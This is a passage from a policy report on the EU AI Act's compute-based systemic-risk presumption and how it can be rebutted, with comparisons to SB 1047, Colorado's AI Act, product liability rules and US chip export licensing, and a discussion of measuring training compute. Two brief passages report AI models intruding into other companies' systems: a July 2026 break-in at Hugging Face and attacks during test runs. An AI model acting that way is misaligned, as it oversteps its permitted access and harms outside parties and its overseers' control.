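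Developers also make the forecasts themselves, and they benefit when the forecasts are low. A developer can lower a model's score by limiting its reasoning time or withholding tools that customers will use. The Commission asks about expected tool use, which should reveal withheld tools, and it can reverse its acceptance of a rebuttal that was based on misleading information. But it may not discover the problem until the model has been on sale for months.

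### A comparison that moves

The presumption uses a fixed number, but the European Commission says it does not regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep improving. It compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification.

This makes the presumption easier to rebut as the leading models move further above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. When they used little more than 10^25 FLOP, any model above the threshold was probably close to them. Once they use 10^27, a new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 will have used about an eightieth of their compute. Better training methods will make it more capable than an older model trained with the same compute, but the leading developers can use those methods too. More of the models above the threshold will then be ordinary ones whose developers have good arguments for rebutting the presumption.

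The Act treats a successful rebuttal as an exception, but rebuttals would no longer be exceptional if most developers above the threshold could make a good case. Article 51 therefore requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. On its page *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission describes the 10^25 threshold as under review.

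A developer benefits less from its model becoming outdated if the Commission has already classified the model. Developers present their arguments with the notification, and the Commission judges the model as of that date. A model that was among the best in the world at notification may be mediocre two years later, but Article 52 provides a route to reassessment only for designated models, not for those that entered the class through the presumption. The Commission might still agree to remove the classification, but the developer has no express right to ask.

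A transitional rule may help developers of some older models rebut the presumption. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. If a developer first notifies the Commission of such a model in 2027, the relevant comparison would seem to be with the most advanced models of that year, which the older model is unlikely to match.

### Designating a model below the line

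If the developer of the example model had stopped at 16 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, the presumption would not apply even if the model scored 84%. For the model to be classified as having systemic risk, the Commission would have to designate it. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models has 60 independent members and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

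Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, which include training data, benchmarks and user numbers. They also include the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the recital on Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* page. Autonomy and tool use can be decisive, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, because a model with modest compute may become much more dangerous once it can act on its own.

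A developer could rebut the presumption by proving that its model is well behind the most capable models, and the Commission could then still designate the model as posing systemic risk because millions of people use it. The two decisions would be consistent, since the rebuttal would concern the model's capabilities and the designation would concern its impact.

If a model is below the threshold, the Commission has to justify covering it. Six months after the Commission designates a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A developer that has no new reasons but thinks the original decision was wrong would have to go to court.

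The Commission can also designate a model whose developer fails to notify. Not notifying gives the developer no legal advantage, because the duties apply from the moment the developer crosses the 10^25 threshold, and the Commission can fine it for the failure.

### The lower figure of 10^23

The systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models, so a model must first qualify as general-purpose. The statute sets no numerical threshold for this. It describes a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a practical indicator, the European Commission's guidelines use training compute above 10^23 FLOP combined with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

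The Commission chose this figure because it is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the usual rule of thumb, such a model reaches 10^23 FLOP after 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^9 parameters) × (16.7 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 1.0 × 10^23 operations

The indicator can be overridden in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets it, because the model generates text and uses ten times the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but the model is not general-purpose if it does only transcription well. The same is true of a model that only reads text aloud. A chess model trained with the same compute does not meet the indicator, because it does not generate language or images. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it is capable across a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's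 FAQ on the guidelines describes the indicator as "not an absolute rule".

A developer whose model crosses the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission and persuade it that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and must meet the duties in the meantime. There is no special procedure at 10^23. The developer of a transcription model above 10^23 decides for itself that the rules do not apply, and risks the Commission disagreeing later. The developer of a small but versatile model can have duties even if the model never crossed a threshold and the Commission never issued a decision.

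The difference is easier to accept because the duties attached to the lower figure are lighter. The developer of an ordinary general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company wrongly included at this level has to do some paperwork, whereas a company above the higher threshold has to run a continuing programme of testing and security.

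### Models that never leave the company

A developer could avoid both thresholds by using a model only internally if the Act does not cover such models, which is still disputed. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use, but the EU Act has no such provision.

The argument that the Act does not cover models used only inside a company starts with the definitions. A developer has duties when it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. A company that keeps a model on its own servers for its own staff does not seem to have supplied it to anyone. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

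*Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, says the Act generally does not apply to internal use, provided the model is not essential for providing a product or service and does not affect individuals' rights. Both conditions come from Recital 97 in the Act's preamble. The Commission's guidelines take the same approach. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using one for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties.

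Much therefore depends on the word "essential". A model that summarises meetings for a company's staff is probably not essential to anything the company sells, but one that writes much of the code for its next commercial model might be. The company would reply that its customers are buying the next model and never use the internal one. No court has settled how direct the connection has to be.

Recital 97 also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of their potentially significant negative effects. If that overrides the exemption for internal processes, the most powerful internal models are covered even when they are not essential to any product. But a recital helps interpret a law and does not create duties by itself, and the articles still refer to placing a model on the market.

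*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines another route, through the Act's rules for AI systems. A system is a model together with other components, such as an interface. The Act covers "putting into service" a system as well as placing it on the market, and putting into service includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. Other provisions cover organisations in the EU that use an AI system, and foreign ones whose system produces output for use in the EU. An American laboratory that runs an internal system only in California could argue that the own-use provision doesn't apply because the system isn't used in the EU, but the provision on output might still apply.

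Pistillo calls it an open question whether internal deployment brings a model or system within the Act, but concludes that the provisions fit together if it does. The Act would still exclude models and systems that a company develops and deploys solely for scientific research, as well as testing before internal deployment. This reading is plausible, though it gives companies a reason to describe as much internal work as possible as science. For example, a company could describe using a model to design its successor as research, even though it is also product development.

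The dispute matters mainly for models that a company never intends to release. If a company will eventually release a model, the duty to assess systemic risks covers the model's whole life, including development before release, and the Commission counts that life from the start of the main training run. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A developer that did the same today would have to assess its model's risks during those months.

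Models used only inside a company can still cause harm outside it. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) describes a July 2026 break-in in which OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act's scope. If they are outside it, a developer can escape the presumption by keeping its most capable model to itself, without sending the Commission any evidence.

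### The record so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. There is no known public record that any developer has filed a rebuttal, or that the Commission has accepted or rejected one.

A developer may still have tried to rebut the presumption. Developers send their notifications through EU SEND, a confidential filing system described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals. Even the list of models is subject to trade secret protection. If a model clearly above 10^25 is missing from the list when it appears, that would suggest a successful rebuttal, though it might also mean that the developer had not notified the Commission.

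Developers may have settled some questions informally. Since August 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has received information from developers and discussed it with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls these dialogues a first tool of choice and says most of the relevant developers have signed the voluntary code of practice for meeting their duties. A company already following the code has less to gain from arguing that it should be exempt. It might also be reluctant to tell a regulator that its model is well behind the leaders while telling customers the opposite.

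The dialogues did not give the AI Office all the information it wanted. In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The Commission could not yet impose fines because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August 2026.

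The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act on 29 August, when the AI Office sent two sets of formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first set as covering safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Both companies had admitted that their models unexpectedly attacked other companies during test runs.

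The news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October, that the requests had also gone to Chinese companies, and that they did not in themselves establish any infringement. The requests show that the Commission is prepared to demand evidence about training data and safety measures. None of the reported questions concerned whether a model above 10^25 FLOP belonged in the systemic-risk class, so they don't indicate how the Commission would treat a rebuttal.

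## Where else does AI law shift the burden of proof?

Under the EU's systemic-risk rules, a developer has to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and must comply in the meantime. Other AI rules assign the burden of proof differently. Some let a developer exempt itself and leave the authorities to find any mistake. Others contain presumptions that favour companies that follow an approved standard, or people injured by a product. US export rules set a default answer for officials reviewing a company's request to sell AI chips abroad.

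| Arrangement | Who benefits | Who decides | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-granted exemption (early drafts of SB 1047; Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act) | The developer | The developer, though authorities can intervene later | The developer's own written assessment |
| Reward for compliance (Colorado's 2024 AI Act; EU harmonised standards) | A company that followed the rules or the standard | A regulator or court, if it investigates | Records showing what the company did |
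| Help for injured people (EU Product Liability Directive) | The claimant | A national court | A safety breach, an obvious malfunction, or signs that a defect is likely |
| Licensing presumption (US chip exports) | The government under a presumption of denial, the exporter under one of approval | The Commerce Department, with other agencies | The exporter's application and supporting documents |

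### The exemption that California dropped

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, at first let developers exempt their own models from most of its safety duties by making a "positive safety determination". Under the March version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a developer could do this before training if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties, or to do $500 million of damage by cyberattack. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for what others might add to the model after training.

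The developer then explained its reasons, under penalty of perjury, in a certificate sent to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. It did not have to wait for the office to agree. A developer that could not make the determination had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. It also had to test the finished model, and could then claim the exemption if the results were good enough.

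By June the bill called this a "limited duty exemption", and the standard had become easier to meet. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that developers had only to "provide reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The 5 June text, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), adds that reasonable assurance does not mean full or practical certainty. It also let a developer claim the exemption if its model's general capability was no greater than that of a model not covered by the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or of another exempt model.

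This would have helped the company in the earlier example, whose weak model took 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It could have picked a harmless model below the threshold, forecast that its own would be no more capable, and filed a certificate, whereas under SB 53 the same forecast makes no difference.

But the shortcut took no account of models with uneven abilities. Also, because one exempt model could serve as the comparison for the next, a mistake about the first could spread to all the others.

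Under the bill, a developer that wrongly exempted its model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties. The deadline gave developers a reason to test quickly, but a developer that found the error after 30 days had much less reason to report it.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption on 18 June 2024. It passed the amended bill by 8 votes to 0, and the new text appeared two days later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The committee gives two reasons in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024).

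One problem was that developers who claimed an exemption before training had to forecast whether the model would be safe, and no official had to check the forecast. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer could not test a model without training it and could not train it without first deciding that it was safe. The Chamber overstated the problem. A developer without an exemption could still train its model if it took the required precautions and no unreasonable risk remained, and could claim the exemption afterwards.

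The committee also argued that the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This argument is less convincing, because the committee accepted in the same analysis that models trained with 10^26 FLOP may turn out to be completely harmless. To address this, it replaced a weak rebuttable presumption with a fixed threshold that the Frontier Model Division could change by regulation from 2027. A public body would then correct an error in the threshold for every developer at once, instead of leaving the companies that stood to gain to correct it one model at a time.

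*Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on LessWrong, defends the exemption as one of two ways the bill aimed its duties at dangerous models, along with the compute threshold, and argues that removing it made the bill more costly without making anyone safer. That is right about any model that really was harmless, but because the bill was vetoed, nobody found out whether developers could have identified those models reliably. The committee could have met the timing objection more narrowly by allowing exemptions only after training, with the test results attached. The bill's scope was still in dispute when it reached the governor, and Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024) notes that the veto highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered.

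### Exempting a system from the EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act also lets developers exempt themselves from some of its rules for particular uses of AI. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and a system intended for one of them is normally high-risk. Its developer must manage risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess the system or have it assessed, and register it. Article 6(3) lets the developer conclude that a listed system does not pose a significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk requirements.

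The system must do at least one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless there is proper human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) summarises how the Commission reads these conditions in draft guidelines from May 2026. The list is exhaustive and each condition is narrow. A developer cannot qualify for the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the system's output, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt. If the tool works out the necessary qualifications itself, it no longer performs a narrow procedural task.

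On the Commission's reading, a system that meets one of the conditions needs no separate assessment of whether it is risky. This makes the exemption easier to apply and check, but it depends on narrow tasks being safe. The draft lists CV parsers, which extract details from applications, among the systems that can be exempt. If a parser regularly failed to recognise foreign degrees, many people could miss out on interviews even though the parser performed only a narrow procedural task.

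A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. A tool that flags when a recruiter departs from past hiring patterns might otherwise be exempt, but not if it evaluated those decisions in light of the recruiter's personal characteristics. Since many Annex III uses involve judging individuals, this exception keeps a lot of the more worrying systems subject to the rules.

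According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a developer cannot avoid the rules for high-risk systems by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes those uses.

Under Article 6(4), a developer relying on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, explaining which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. No official approves the exemption in advance. An authority can open an evaluation only if it has "sufficient reason" to think the developer has misclassified the system, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80*.

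If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, the developer must correct the problem in every affected system it has made available in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 80* page says a developer also faces fines if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. That motive will be hard to prove when the developer has a plausible assessment on file. A developer with a borderline system therefore has good reason to claim the exemption and wait to see if it is challenged.

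This is why registration was disputed in the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed no longer requiring developers to register exempt systems. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection bodies advised against this, arguing that it would undermine accountability and public trust. Parliament and the Council kept registration but shortened the form. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) call registration crucial for market surveillance and describe the simpler version as more proportionate. Parliament and the Council were right to keep it, because an authority that needs a reason to investigate a system is unlikely to find one if it doesn't know the system exists.

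The Omnibus also changed the rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under the final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used solely for convenience, performance or other non-safety purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission reads Article 6(3) as having no similar check on consequences.

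The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so nobody will know for some time how often developers exempt themselves or how often they are wrong. Article 6(3) still has a better chance of working than SB 1047's exemption did, because a company selling interview-scheduling software knows what its product does and doesn't have to guess the way a company about to train a frontier model does.

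### Presumptions that reward compliance

Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a presumption to protect companies that complied with it. The act required companies that developed or used AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. If the Attorney General sued, the court would presume that a company had taken reasonable care if it had complied with the relevant section of the act and any further rules made by the Attorney General. For a company using such a system, compliance included running a risk management programme, assessing the system's impact and telling people about its use.

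Read literally, the presumption was circular, because the section a company had to comply with to earn it also contained the duty of reasonable care. The sensible reading is that a company that met the section's specific duties was presumed to have used reasonable care. The Attorney General could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the company's own assessments had revealed discrimination and that the company had done nothing about it.

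The argument for this design is that "reasonable care" is vague, and a company that does the prescribed work should be able to predict how a court will treat it. The danger is that an employer could complete every assessment on time and keep using a biased system, and the state would then have to prove that the employer had been careless. Only the Attorney General could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it, even with good evidence. Governor Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In 2025 they postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

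The EU uses a similar incentive called the presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write technical standards at the Commission's request, and a standard becomes "harmonised" when the EU publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A developer that follows a harmonised standard on risk management is presumed to meet the AI Act's risk management requirements, as far as the standard covers them. An authority can still find that the system breaks the law, but it then has to explain what is wrong with a system that met the standard, or with the standard itself.

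Besides giving a manufacturer an advantage in a dispute, applying harmonised standards allows it, under certain EU product laws, to assess its own product without an outside body. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or official common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. A standard that is too lenient would therefore weaken the presumption and also remove an independent check.

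The presumption's value depends on the standards, which are late. Data Protection Report found that three were available as public drafts in May 2026 and most of the others were still in preparation. The Omnibus recitals acknowledge that the delay made compliance more burdensome than expected, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They defend standards as a source of legal certainty and lower costs, particularly for small companies. That defence is strongest where a standard sets a test that a product can fail. A standard that only requires a company to have a documented process would have the same weakness as the Colorado presumption.

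The Omnibus goes further on cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, is "deemed" to comply with the AI Act's security requirements. That wording leaves less room for contrary evidence than a presumption does, and comes close to the conclusive presumptions described earlier.

Developers of general-purpose models can also benefit from the presumption of conformity once there are harmonised standards for their duties. For now they have the voluntary code of practice, which does not create a presumption.

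### Presumptions that help injured people

A person injured by an AI product usually knows much less about it than the manufacturer does. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, includes several presumptions to address this. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient a dangerous overdose. The patient must normally prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Under Article 10, the court presumes the defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. It also presumes the defect if the patient shows that the pump breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that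 it caused the overdose if an overdose is the kind of harm such a defect typically causes.

Another rule applies when disclosure doesn't help, as when a manufacturer hands over millions of model parameters that no expert can interpret. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving her case, particularly because of technical complexity, she need only show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and the court then presumes it. Under the directive's recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make her case harder to prove.

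The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, and can also dispute whether the patient's difficulties are excessive. The patient has to prove something first, and the manufacturer has the logs, the test results and the engineers. This is the main answer to companies that may object to being made liable for harm they did not cause. A presumption triggered by withheld evidence is unlikely to become meaningless, because the manufacturer can avoid it only by producing the evidence. The rule for complex cases is more fragile, because few claimants will benefit if national courts rarely accept that a difficulty is excessive, or demand expensive expert reports to show that a defect is likely.

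In these cases, a breach of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would probably count as a breach of mandatory safety requirements. But if the developer had exempted its system under Article 6(3), the claimant would first have to show that the exemption was wrong. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, she would have to rebut the presumption of conformity before she could use the presumption of a defect.

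The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, and only individuals can claim. It doesn't help a small business that loses customers because an AI tool wrongly labels it a fraud risk. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with such claims under national negligence law. A claimant who proved a company's fault could have relied on a presumption that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output or its failure to produce an output.

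The presumption was modest because the claimant still had to prove fault. For high-risk systems, it did not apply if the company showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove causation. The Commission chose it over a full reversal of the burden of proof to avoid discouraging innovation. Even so, it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

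### Presumptions in export licensing

In US export control, a presumption is an instruction to officials about how to treat licence applications. Companies need a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department publishes the approach it will take to each application. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse, while under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the exporter gives them a reason to make an exception. In a case-by-case review, officials start with no presumption either way.

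The United States adopted a presumption of denial for exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The argument for it is that officials can't reliably find out what happens to a chip after it leaves the country, or get it back if they were wrong to approve the sale. In January 2026 the Commerce Department switched to case-by-case review for some powerful chips that fall below set performance limits, including Nvidia's H200. Exporters must show, among other things, that the sales will not cause shortages for American customers, that they have screened the buyer, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. Supporters of selling to China, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that refusing to sell pushes Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers and weakens American influence over the technology.

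These conditions give an exporter a clearer idea of what to prove than a bare presumption of denial did. But an exporter that meets them has no right to a licence, and US law largely shields licensing decisions from ordinary court review. A developer that loses an argument with the European Commission can ask a court to review whether the evidence supported the decision, while a chip exporter mostly has to ask the government to reconsider.

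The result of an export licence application can depend more on policy than on proof. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences for the same chip would be granted.

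## How well does training compute identify the models that need oversight?

If training compute is a poor guide to danger, a law based on it will make more mistakes, whether it uses a fixed line or a rebuttable presumption. It will cover some harmless models above the threshold (false positives) and miss some dangerous ones below it (false negatives). A right of rebuttal lets developers correct false positives but not false negatives, because a developer has no reason to object when the law misses its model.

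Erben and colleagues give four reasons for using compute anyway. It tracks capability, developers can estimate it in advance, and outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so the duties fall mainly on well-funded companies. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, consider compute a much more suitable initial filter than any other proposed metric. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and advise against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

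### Does more compute mean more capability?

Language models trained with more compute are usually better at predicting text. In a chart of 231 models that Erben and colleagues reproduce, loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, falls as training runs get larger. But compute correlates only weakly with a model's average benchmark performance across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. That is awkward for lawmakers, because the dangers they worry about, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, depend on particular skills.

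Compute is also a rough guide among the leading models. The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but it never held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI shows the record passing from a June model with 147.5 points to OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August. GPT-4.5, another very large model, had been "widely seen as disappointing" that February, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

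A single compute total also doesn't show what a model is good at. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and the mathematics version, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A regulator can infer from training compute that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is probably far more capable than one trained with 10^23, but compute is much less useful for ranking two models whose totals differ by a factor of three.

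### How accurately can anyone measure it?

The hardware-based method depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The chips in the earlier 35-day example each sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If their peak speed is 10^15 FLOP per second, their utilisation was 40%.

Erben and colleagues report that utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%. The same run would total 6 × 10^24 FLOP at 20%, below the EU's threshold, and 1.8 × 10^25 at 60%, above it. A developer can measure utilisation during training, but the EU expects an estimate before training begins.

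*Thomson* (2026), a model report from August, shows how much the assumed utilisation rate can matter. It follows the EU's hardware-based method and calculates about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, using utilisation rates measured while training the smaller one. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given less than half that figure. Both results are far below 10^25, so the choice made no legal difference, but it could decide whether the law covers a model close to the threshold.

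The parameter-based method does not depend on utilisation, but it omits some of the computation needed to process long texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the method's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a more detailed estimate of 4.06 × 10^25. The difference is small, about 6%, partly because only about 5% of the model's training used very long texts. It would be larger for a model trained mainly on long documents.

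The two methods differ by more than that. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found an average gap of about 1.4 times, and they cite earlier research that put the maximum at about two times. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the parameter-based total for the example model is 1.2 × 10^25 and the hardware-based total is 1.4 times lower, the mean is 1.01 × 10^25, which keeps the model just above the threshold.

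Deciding which compute to count can matter even more than measuring it. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the compute used to generate moves, because the moves depended on the model's state at the time and would be much less useful for training another model.

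They also consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. The total could be 10^26 FLOP, the sum of all ten, or 10^25, the compute of the largest. They recommend counting only the largest, since combining models mostly reuses abilities that the parts already have. This choice changes the total tenfold, which is more than the two methods of measurement could plausibly differ.

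Measurement error matters for models close to a compute threshold, and many models are. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP, with numerical estimates for 25 of them. Nine of those estimates are less than twice that threshold, so a twofold error could put any of the nine below it. Erben and colleagues play down measurement error on the grounds that compute thresholds work on a scale of tenfold differences, but this reasoning holds only for models far from the threshold.

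One of the nine is Inflection-2.5. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's training compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The researchers listed it at 10^25 FLOP anyway, because it outperformed the company's previous model, which had used that much.

### Can outsiders check the figures?

Outsiders often have too little information to check a developer's total. Epoch AI labels only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision and gives no figure for eight, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI may estimate compute from benchmark scores. It tested this approach on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, but the model used 7.9 × 10^24,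 which is below it.

Regulators can demand documents that independent researchers never see, but so far they mostly rely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary system, and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported compute. Cloud companies hold billing and usage records that could help, but Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which would make it hard for the Commission to require those records.

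Erben and colleagues also suggest comparing a developer's hardware-based and parameter-based compute totals, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. This would expose a developer that had left out most of its training, but it would not settle whether a model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP or 1.1 × 10^25. Developers have the most to gain from a low figure in close cases like this.

### How many models do the lines cover?

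Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025. It includes 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but could be above it. Only Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, are listed above 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and the researchers think the true total could be as low as 5 × 10^25, which would put the model below the thresholds in American state laws.

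The current totals must be higher. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* page, developers announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 FLOP during 2024. If they merely kept up that pace after June 2025, the total would be about 70 by December 2026.

Three groups of researchers published forecasts of model counts in 2025. Erben and colleagues predicted how many models in total would have exceeded 10^25 by various dates between August 2025 and August 2026. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, Epoch AI extrapolated trends in investment, hardware and the number of notable models released each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning estimated how much compute the world would have for AI up to 2028 and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

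| Source | What it counts | Number of models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, list to mid-2025 | Public models at or above 10^25 FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more |
| Erben and colleagues | All models above 10^25, August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 at the lowest point of the range, 2,007 at the highest |
| Epoch AI, forecast for the start of 2027 | Notable models above 10^26 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) |
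| Epoch AI, forecast for 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 | 235 (61 to 528 in other scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning | Models each year within about 3, 10 and 30 times of the largest run | About 7, 15 and 21 to 22 |

The range from 25 to 2,007 is too wide to help a regulator decide how many staff to hire. The known total in mid-2025 was near the bottom of that range, and even 70 models would be far below the top. But the list includes only publicly disclosed models, and it counts a base model and its fine-tuned versions as one. Epoch AI's forecast also counts versions together, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model. A regulator that treated each substantially modified version as a new model would have more models to oversee.

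Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. They expect the number close to the largest training run to stay roughly the same from year to year, though their 90% confidence intervals are wide. If the largest run is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at one-tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP and would cover about 15 new models a year. A legislature would still have to work out how to write a threshold that moves with the largest run into law.

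As more models cross a compute threshold, many of them will be far from the most advanced, though this does not necessarily mean they are harmless. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it will remain above the EU's threshold of 10^25 however old it gets. Erben and colleagues believe that this threshold already covers previous generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommend raising it to 10^26.

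The cost of training doesn't keep the group small either. The list includes models from Mistral and Inflection as well as the technology giants.

### Capable models below the line

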